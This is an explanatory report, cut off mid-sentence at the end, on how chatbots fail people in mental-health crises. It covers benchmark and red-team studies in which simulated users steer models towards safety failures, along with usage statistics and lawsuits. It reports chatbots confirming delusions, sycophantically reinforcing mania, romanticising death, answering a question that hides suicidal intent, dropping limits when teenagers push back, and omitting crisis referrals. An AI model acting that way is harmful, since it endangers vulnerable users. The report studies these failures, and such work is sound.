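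## How often do chatbots give harmful replies in tests?

Researchers measure harmful replies in two main ways. In a vignette test, they give a chatbot a short written case or message and grade the reply. In other tests, the chatbot talks with a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in distress through a whole conversation. In both, testers choose situations where chatbots are likely to do badly, so a 20% failure rate does not mean that a chatbot harms 20% of its users. Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Some tests count only replies that encourage something dangerous, while others also count a kind and sensible reply that leaves out a crisis line.

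### Single replies to signs of serious illness

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and human therapists replied to ten messages. A psychiatrist on the team wrote two messages for each of five kinds of symptom: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions or compulsions. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was appropriate by answering a yes-or-no question based on clinical guidelines. Its judgments closely matched those of a mental health practitioner and a computer scientist who checked 100 replies.

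The models were GPT-4o and four versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2023 or 2024. The researchers gave them instructions summarising good therapeutic practice, which greatly improved their replies, but no model replied appropriately more than about 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. The models replied appropriately to mania almost every time and to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. Five commercial therapy chatbots averaged around 50% overall, though each answered only the ten messages. In an earlier test, Grabb and colleagues had found harmful replies across a range of conditions.

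In one of the suicidal messages, a person mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question whose answer could help with a suicide attempt. GPT-4o expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a professional, and answered the question. The facts it gave would be harmless in a guidebook, so harmful training text is unlikely to explain the reply. The model either did not connect the job loss with the question, or did and answered anyway.

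The low score on delusions is harder to interpret. One message comes from a person who believes they are dead, and a reply passed only if it told the person that they were probably alive. Every model failed, but each also asked the person to say more. Some of these replies may have been defensible, since flatly contradicting a delusion can end the conversation. Noni, a chatbot from the therapy platform 7 Cups, did much worse. It confirmed the delusion by sympathising with the person about the difficult feelings that follow death.

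Two newer comparisons also suggest that chatbots more often leave something out than say something dangerous. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao on cases of depression in older people, with 90 replies from each. ChatGPT made a major safety error in 5.6% of replies, Gemini in 10.0% and Doubao in 16.7%. But when a case called for a crisis response, which accounted for 30 of each chatbot's replies, only 40% of ChatGPT's replies, 27% of Gemini's and 13% of Doubao's contained everything the graders were looking for.

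The second comparison concerns a banner that can appear alongside the written reply in ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The banner offers help and links to the US suicide and crisis line. Two days after the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing under what conditions it appeared (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote seven cases of people with suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, one with normal medical test results and one without. They ran every version 16 times, varying the person's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the person faced barriers to care.

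The banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 versions, and in 41 of 224 replies, by the counts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement. In one case, about a 27-year-old who had thought of a particular suicide method, the banner appeared in all 16 replies without test results and in none when normal blood test results were included, although a normal blood test doesn't show whether someone is at risk of suicide.

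The banner appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17%) to people who had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 replies (20%) to people who had not. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this pattern as inverted, but the counts give little support for that, because with so few cases the order could easily reverse. The test does establish that the banner was unpredictable.

A missing banner is an omission, and the written replies were often better. In the 27-year-old's case, all 32 replies advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians who set the standard considered acceptable. The study is better known for finding that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, but those emergencies involved asthma and diabetes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test may have lowered the chatbot's score by making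 it choose one of four letters and forbidding clarifying questions. The format was much the same in every suicidal case, so it cannot easily explain why the banner appeared for some people and not others.

### Stigma and textbook advice

Moore and colleagues also tested for stigma, the failure with the most plausible link to training text, using questions from a US survey of public attitudes. Each model read a short description of someone with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, then answered questions such as whether it would work closely with this person or how likely the person was to be violent. The researchers varied the person's race, gender and education and asked 1,008 questions in all.

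GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75% of the time. Neither gave stigmatising answers about people with daily troubles. Almost all the models gave harsher answers about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than about depression, and every model always answered against having a person with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

Many people hold the same attitudes in roughly the same order, so the models probably absorbed them from what people write. The test does not prove this, because nobody retrained a model without the stigmatising text. It also measured survey answers, not replies to users. A model that answers "unwilling" when asked about working with someone who has schizophrenia may still reply kindly to a user who mentions the diagnosis. Moore and colleagues point out that people's answers to such surveys do not always match their behaviour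 either.

Training text can also cause problems when nothing in it is false or hostile. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues worked with mental health practitioners for 18 months, until October 2024. Seven trained peer counsellors instructed models to use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts, and then tried the models on themselves in 110 sessions. The models included GPT-3 through GPT-4 and versions of Llama and Claude. For another 27 sessions, the researchers had a model write the counsellor's next reply in real counselling transcripts that clients had agreed to publish. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the results.

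From these reviews and the counsellors' weekly discussions, the researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation and grouped them under five themes: ignoring the person's context, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and poor handling of safety and crises. The study gives no failure rate, but it is useful because practitioners noticed kinds of problem that a checklist about suicide would miss. Saying "I understand", for example, counts as deceptive empathy because it suggests an emotional connection that does not exist.

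One violation was applying a method too rigidly. The models repeatedly classed very different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT label for seeing things as all good or all bad. A psychologist complained that a chatbot had reduced a client's experience to rote definitions from self-help books. If a woman says that her manager criticises everything she does, a model may tell her that she is thinking in extremes because many CBT worksheets respond to such statements that way. A good counsellor would first find out whether the statement is true. Cleaner training text would not fix this, because the model is already drawing on respectable material.

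### Simulated users who push for a bad reply

Single replies cannot show whether a chatbot stays safe as a conversation develops. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a system called SIM-VAIL to test chatbots over whole conversations. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as agreement with a belief, reassurance, or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

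Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It had to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure without asking directly for dangerous instructions. A conversation ended when the simulated user judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Because the simulated users were trying to cause failures, these scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

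The nine chatbots came from five companies and dated from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Since Claude models had played the users and done the scoring, the researchers repeated Claude Sonnet 4.5's test with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's in the main test. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

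Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also rose as conversations went on, fastest for psychosis and mania. The chatbots behaved significantly better with mentally healthy users who wanted the same six things. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the worst results come from a loop in which a chatbot's normally supportive habit reinforces the user's illness. Praise for an ambitious plan can encourage most people, but it may strengthen a manic episode in a man who has hardly slept for four days and wants to put his savings into the plan.

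Two further experiments suggest that the conversation itself causes much of this behaviour. In the first, the researchers rewrote the user's message just before the first seriously concerning reply in calmer terms and had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was much safer. In the second, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were somewhat less concerning for at least five exchanges. So a chatbot follows both the user's lead and its own earlier replies, which fits sycophancy better than recall of harmful text.

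Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that reducing one kind of harm may increase another. Making a chatbot more empathic so that it stops encouraging risky acts may also make it easier to depend on. They did not measure this trade-off, but their data suggest it is limited. Across 13 kinds of risk, one general factor explained 62% of the variation, so conversations that were bad in one respect were usually bad in others. A second factor, which separated dependence and excessive reassurance from stigma and harm to others, explained only 8.5%. Developers can probably reduce both kinds of harm at once, but tests that cover only overt harm could miss growing dependence.

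### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, found much larger differences between products than between types of user. The researchers, most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested the public versions of two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general-purpose chatbots between May and July 2026. For Character.AI, they chose three personas: a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader".

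A language model played six people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who were having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. Each conversation lasted 20 exchanges, and there were 960 in total. GPT-5.4 checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as making death sound attractive, agreeing with hopeless beliefs, shaming the user and posing as a substitute for professional care. Six experts reviewed the definitions of these behaviours but not GPT-5.4's judgements.

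| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist persona | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader persona | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend persona | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The therapist persona did worst on this measure, so a professional label doesn't indicate safety. Even the two safest chatbots behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations (48.3% for GPT-5.5 and 46.7% for Claude Sonnet 5). The standard was strict, since a single poorly judged sentence in 20 replies was enough to count. The nine behaviours also included "substituting professional care", one of the definitions the experts agreed on least.

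Such details can't explain so wide a gap between products. The gap also grew as users moved from suicidal thoughts to planning, when the danger was greatest. GPT-5.5's share of conversations with five or more instances fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika averaged 6 instances per conversation with users who had suicidal thoughts and 18 with those who were planning suicide. The companion apps shamed users less at the planning stage, but they agreed with harmful beliefs more often and did more to move the plan forward.

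Chatbots that recognised a crisis did not always reply safely. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, yet it was among the most harmful chatbots. The companion apps often listened without judgement, but their rate of referral to crisis help was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots.

Liao and colleagues cannot tell whether the companion apps' failures come from training, operator instructions or product design. Language that romanticises death is common in fiction, in songs and on harmful forums, so a model that plays characters could have learned it from any of them. But the three personas ran on the same Character.AI model, and companies that make companion apps have reasons to let them go along with a user's mood. The sharp rise at the planning stage also suggests that the apps were following the user's lead, although GPT-5.4 may have detected harm more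 easily when the conversation became more explicit.

### Conversations with teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these tests, which concerns users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote most of its 106 starting scenarios, which cover urgent danger, health advice and relationships with the chatbot. The researchers turned these into 983 versions in which the teenager reveals more or less, accepts or declines help, or pushes back when the chatbot sets a limit. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 recent models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the replies on 22 safety criteria.

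Each conversation ran either without added instructions or with instructions based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. The added instructions gave the user's age and told the model to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, discourage emotional dependence and refuse harmful requests. They cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every model improved.

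| What the chatbot failed at | No added instructions | With teen-aware instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Discouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Avoiding help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Avoiding romantic or sexual content | 26% | 5% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

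In both overall figures, a model failed a criterion for a scenario if it failed in even one version of that scenario, so the figures are not shares of replies or conversations. Failure rates are lower when the versions are compared individually. Without the added instructions, models failed 19.9% of criteria when the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. With the instructions, both rates were about 13%.

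The improvement on emotional dependence is also less complete than it looks. Many replies moved only from a fail to a partial pass, and by the published percentages the share that fully met the standard rose from about 4% to only 18%. Replies to indirect signs of suicide risk showed no measurable improvement. For example, a girl might write that she has been giving away her favourite things because she won't need them. Instructions to direct teenagers in immediate danger to crisis support don't help if the model doesn't recognise this as a warning sign.

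Models gave in more often when teenagers pushed back against a limit. Without the added instructions, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental health diagnoses and 9.7 for advice on medication. When teenagers declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instructions and 1.6 points with them.

For nine of the models, the reasoning written before each reply was saved. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not plan every necessary step, 58% failed, compared with 14% when it also planned every step. The last group may contain easier cases, and saved reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model arrives at its reply. Still, Goel and colleagues also found, when they gave models labels and a protocol, that recognizing a risk achieves little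 by itself.

Models sometimes identified a risk but deliberately skipped a step. The stated reason was almost always that the teenager had refused it. Respecting a refusal is usually polite, and most training text about conversation would support doing so. But when a teenager is thinking about self-harm and doesn't want anyone to know, respecting the refusal leaves them alone with the problem.

### Spotting distress but leaving out help

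In October 2026, TIME reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help (Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The research was probably *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI. *DistressBench* tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with users' messages written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. The user sent one message in 299 conversations and three in nearly all the others. Clinicians wrote a separate checklist for each conversation, whereas VERA-MH, another test of replies to suicide risk, applies one standard to every conversation.

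The checklists contained 6,901 items in total, and the clinicians gave more weight to the more important ones. Three model judges voted on whether the final reply satisfied each item. A model's score for a conversation was therefore

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$ and $\ell_i$ is 1 if at least two judges considered it satisfied and 0 otherwise. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest average, 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. Example replies that clinicians had edited with the checklists in front of them scored 98.7%.

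The median model did very well on what it should avoid and much less well on what it should do.

| Part of a good reply | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calming the crisis | 46.0% | 74.6% |
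| Explaining the limits of a chatbot | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The low score in the last row matters less than it seems to, because it partly reflects how the researchers built the test. The model that drafted the checklists included a disclaimer in every one.

The finding closest to TIME's headline is that models missed at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis. But Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice, such as suggesting that the user talk to someone but not naming the specific service the clinician wanted. If the sample is typical, chatbots offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations where they recognised the crisis. In some other conversations, models mentioned help early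 on but left it out of the final reply, which was the only one that counted.

Replies scored about the same however urgent the danger was, with averages ranging from 70.0% for users planning to harm themselves to 71.9% for those acting on a plan. One model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

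Rein and colleagues then tested whether models leave things out because they can't do better. They showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one of which met a checklist item that the model had missed. When told the item, the models nearly always identified the reply that met it, but when asked only which reply was better, they usually chose the other one. This pattern accounted for 85% of the marks they had lost. The models also often justified the omission, most often when the missing item was a step towards help.

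Some of this preference was about style, since the models were more willing to choose the fuller reply when another model had written it. Leaving out a phone number may also sometimes be right, when a person wants to talk and does not need another one. But the experiment makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for most omissions. The models have learned, most likely in post-training, to prefer a different kind of reply from the one these clinicians wanted.

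### What has improved

Openly harmful content has become uncommon in replies from leading general-purpose chatbots, at least in short conversations. By 2026, the median model met 94.5% of the items on avoiding such content. The best evidence of progress is SIM-VAIL's comparison of older and newer models from the same companies, because every model took the same test. Moore and colleagues also found that the Llama 3.1 models replied far more appropriately than Llama 2.

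Newer or larger models don't always do better, however. In Moore and colleagues' test, larger Llama 3.1 models were no more appropriate than smaller ones. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9% on DistressBench, below the 88.4% of the earlier Muse Spark 1.2. Among the current models in SAFE-Teen, failure rates without added instructions ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Switching between two equally recent chatbots may therefore affect a person's safety more than waiting a year for an update.

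Results also don't carry over well from one test to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an almost perfect score in SIM-VAIL, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, showed some harmful behaviour in 46.7% of conversations in Liao and colleagues' test. The newer model may not be worse, because the second test used only suicidal users, ran for twice as many exchanges and counted a conversation as harmful if it contained a single lapse.

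In 2026, chatbots still miss indirect signs of danger, give in under pressure, and recognise crises without doing enough about them. Long conversations also remain difficult. In a study by Rein and colleagues, trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and tried to make it fail. They succeeded in 18, and the most common failure was sycophancy, which occurred in 15.

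### Which failures could come from training text?

None of these tests traced a harmful reply to a training document, so sorting the replies by cause means judging which cause is most plausible.

| Failure | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence | Attitudes absorbed from training text |
| Standard CBT labels that don't fit the person | Sound training text, badly applied |
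| Romanticising death in companion apps | Training text, the persona's instructions or agreement with the user |
| Confirming delusions or hopeless beliefs | Agreement with the user |
| Dropping a limit or a referral after the user objects | Agreement with the user |
| Answering a factual question that hides suicidal intent | Failure to infer danger, or to act on it |
| Missing referrals and incomplete crisis advice | Omission, probably shaped by post-training |
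| Missing crisis banners and blank replies | Omission by separate safety software |

Harmful training text is a leading explanation only for the first row and a possible one for the third. It may also contribute to the others. A model may agree with a hopeless user more fluently because it has read thousands of hopeless posts, and some omissions may reflect how seldom forum users ask each other about immediate safety. But in most of the failures that clinicians and model judges recorded, the harmful idea came from the user, or the reply lacked something it should have contained.

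## What is known about harm to real users?

Tests of chatbots examine only what they write, so they can't show whether a user who gets a harmful reply acts on it, argues with it or closes the app. Researchers can only find out by studying real users, and so far few have done so.

### What researchers have studied

In August 2026, Diel and colleagues published a broad review of research on harm to mental health from language-model chatbots. They searched five databases and some other sources, found 3,137 records, and kept 119 articles.

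| Subject | Articles | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms in general | 32 | Argument, with no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Vignette and benchmark tests (18 articles) |
| Relying on chatbots to think or study | 15 | Correlations, interviews and three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Correlations from one-off questionnaires (19 articles) |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Theory (6 articles) and one benchmark test |

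The 32 general articles name 22 kinds of harm. Privacy comes up most often, in 13 articles, followed by hallucination and bias in 12 each. These counts reflect what people who write about chatbots worry about, and we can infer little from them about how often each harm occurs. Some of the harms don't involve a bad reply. For example, when the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one.

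The 29 articles on mental health support are the most relevant to the clinicians' objection. They include the 18 vignette and benchmark studies and five interview studies, but only two studies of how chatbots reply to actual patients, one case report and one user survey. Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet researched whether harmful replies make users' mental health worse, so no study in the review shows whether they do.

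The one user survey suggested that harmful content is uncommon for regular users. This is mildly reassuring, but a survey misses people who have stopped using the chatbot or are too ill to answer. Users may also fail to recognise a harmful reply. The student whose chatbot reassured her about her weight, for example, would probably report no problem. The same survey linked companion apps to worse mental health, which could mean that the apps harm mental health or that people with poor mental health are more likely to use them.

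Two studies of dependence suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the link. One followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In the other, a randomised trial with 981 participants, the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Neither study isolated the effect of harmful replies, so neither rules out that such replies do damage.

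In their review, Diel and colleagues deliberately left out articles about benefits, did not grade the quality of the studies, and agreed only moderately on which articles to include. They warn against reading their results as evidence that chatbots are mostly harmful.

### How many users are in crisis?

The largest figures about real users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week.

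| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers suicidal thoughts and indirect signs. Some people appear in more than one row.

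OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed descriptions of the signs of each kind of distress, having clinicians review the descriptions, and using automatic detection to look for those signs in real conversations. No outside body has verified the results. OpenAI calls them an initial analysis and warns that small changes in method can alter them a lot because the signs are so rare. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is planning suicide. Among a million users, a detector that caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others would flag 900 correctly and 999 wrongly,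 so the estimate would be almost twice the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but it gives no error rates, so outsiders can't correct the estimates.

Even perfect estimates would measure distress, not the harm ChatGPT caused. A woman who types that she is planning to end her life counts towards the 0.15% whether the chatbot's reply persuades her to call a friend or deepens her despair. Among 900 million users, many would be in crisis in any week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The estimates also miss some harm. A man who puts off seeing a doctor about his depression because a chatbot told him not to worry might never write anything the detector would flag.

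OpenAI comes closer to measuring harmful replies. It reports that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by about 65% in real use. But it doesn't give the rate before or after, so the fall could have been from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

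### Individual cases

A good case report can establish what a person and a chatbot wrote to each other, and in what order, but not how common such cases are or whether the person would have become ill anyway. Diel and colleagues make the same point about press reports and court filings, which are the source of most individual cases.

The difficulty of telling whether a chatbot contributed to an illness is clearest in reports of "AI psychosis", a popular label without an agreed clinical definition for delusions that appear or grow worse during heavy chatbot use. Even before chatbots, people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often searched online for explanations of their experiences. A long conversation full of delusions may therefore be a symptom of an illness that had already begun. It may also have made the illness worse, since a chatbot that agrees can give the impression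 that someone else shares the belief. To distinguish these possibilities, a clinician would need the dated conversation and an account from family or medical records of when the person's sleep, behaviour and beliefs first changed.

A reply that seemed helpful at the time can also lead to harm. In interviews and forum posts that Diel and colleagues reviewed, users of companion apps described cravings, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. These accounts are good evidence that some users feel harmed, though people who post about a bad experience may differ from those who don't.

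### What the lawsuits allege

Lawsuits often quote conversations at length, but a complaint gives one side's account before a court has tested it. Many of the private suits against OpenAI are part of a joint proceeding in San Francisco, where the court combined twelve cases in February 2026 (*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, National Law Review, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

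One of the later cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation representing his family, describes him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the complaint alleges that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. It also alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he wrote about suicide.

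If this account is right, the chatbot introduced harmful ideas rather than just agreeing with them. That makes the case unusually close to what the clinicians worry about, which is a model repeating harmful text from its training. But the ideas allegedly came from ancient philosophy, which a filter for dangerous web pages would not remove.

Tech Justice Law also represents Mariah Hill, who wanted to communicate with a deceased loved one, and Garrett Works, who wanted a reliable source of information. It alleges that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led both to develop psychosis, and reports that they are recovering. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a similar suit by a man with bipolar disorder. He alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT, which drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

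In a different kind of case, centered on false information, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a serious blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The advice could have come from unreliable text or been a hallucination.

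| Allegation | Who makes it | What it would be an example of |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave information about self-harm | Plaintiffs in the first twelve San Francisco cases | Repeated content and missed danger |
| ChatGPT gave false medical advice | The Florida pastor | Repeated content or hallucination |
| ChatGPT introduced bleak philosophical ideas | The Habib family | Repeated content, probably from respectable sources, and encouragement |
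| ChatGPT reinforced delusions | Hill, Works and the man with bipolar disorder | Encouragement |
| ChatGPT did not end a conversation about suicide or call for help | The Habib family | Missed danger |

The lawsuits are therefore mostly about encouragement and missed danger, where chatbots also do worst in tests. But lawyers choose claims they think they can win, and it is easier to show that a chatbot encouraged someone than to trace its words to a source in secret training data.

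### What OpenAI replies

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the deaths. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family sued in 2025, it told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited his messages about suicidal thoughts that had begun years before he used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

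Neither point is conclusive. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still give harmful replies in between. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been at risk without ChatGPT, but such thoughts also make a person more vulnerable to a bad reply. The Habib family's lawyers, by contrast, deny that there was any earlier illness, and the court will have to examine both accounts.

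OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT has sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because the detection software underestimated how serious the content was. It also describes work to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations. The admission covers ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to the people who received them.

### The state suits

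On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent investigations.

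The states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI made users dependent through sycophancy and imitation of human emotion, and collected children's data without proper consent. A state could probably win on the main charge by showing that the safety claims misled people, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so a victory might provide little evidence about causation.

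Eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms teenagers. OpenAI responded that "no system can be perfect" and that it has built protections for teenagers, such as parental controls and break reminders (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June, and British Columbia in September. Texas has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's chatbot often gives harmful advice, in breach of consumer protection law (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

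### Where the cases stood in December 2026

Focal News reported that the San Francisco proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. Lawyers had told the court in July to expect at least 50. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which can make a company responsible for a defect even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that it is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service and predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation.

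The rulings reported so far are procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone. A federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court, as Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Another federal judge let a case about a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

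### Evidence that chatbots help

According to Diel and colleagues, early reviews and meta-analyses have found that chatbots that use language models have potential as clinical tools. But the studies they covered typically involved purpose-built tools, extra safeguards or supervision by clinicians, while most reports of severe harm concern general-purpose chatbots that people used alone. The benefits found in those studies therefore can't be compared directly with the reported harms.

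In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults either to use Therabot, a purpose-built tool that runs on a language model, or to join a waiting list. The participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression and anxiety had improved more in the Therabot group. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard people don't have when they use ChatGPT at home. The trial compared Therabot only with a waiting list, so it can't show whether Therabot works better than a self-help book or a weekly call from a volunteer.

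In *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, Bucher, Egger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies of language models in mental health care published up to April 2025. Most tested whether a model could do a task, such as sorting posts by symptom. Few measured whether the model helped patients or evaluated its safety. Older trials of scripted apps found improvements in symptoms, but the safety record of those apps doesn't apply to language models.

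Surveys do cover unsupervised use of general-purpose chatbots. In the earlier of RAND's two surveys of young Americans, about 93% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. Feeling heard late at night has some value even if symptoms don't change. But people also tend to like replies that agree with them, even when those replies encourage them to avoid what they fear.

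### What study would settle causation?

Distress leads people to chatbots, so regular users would have worse mental health on average even if the replies had no effect. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning users to different versions of a chatbot at random. It would be unethical to give people in crisis a chatbot designed to reply badly, but companies regularly release updates meant to make replies safer. A company could give such an update to a random half of consenting users a few months before the rest, while nobody yet knows whether it helps.

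Independent researchers who didn't know which version each person had would then follow both groups with symptom questionnaires and health records, and help anyone in danger. They would also need to grade a sample of replies to confirm that the versions differed almost only in how often they gave harmful ones. If users of the safer version did better, the harmful replies were very likely making people worse.

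The number of people required depends on the outcome. For an outcome that someone either has or doesn't have, each group needs roughly

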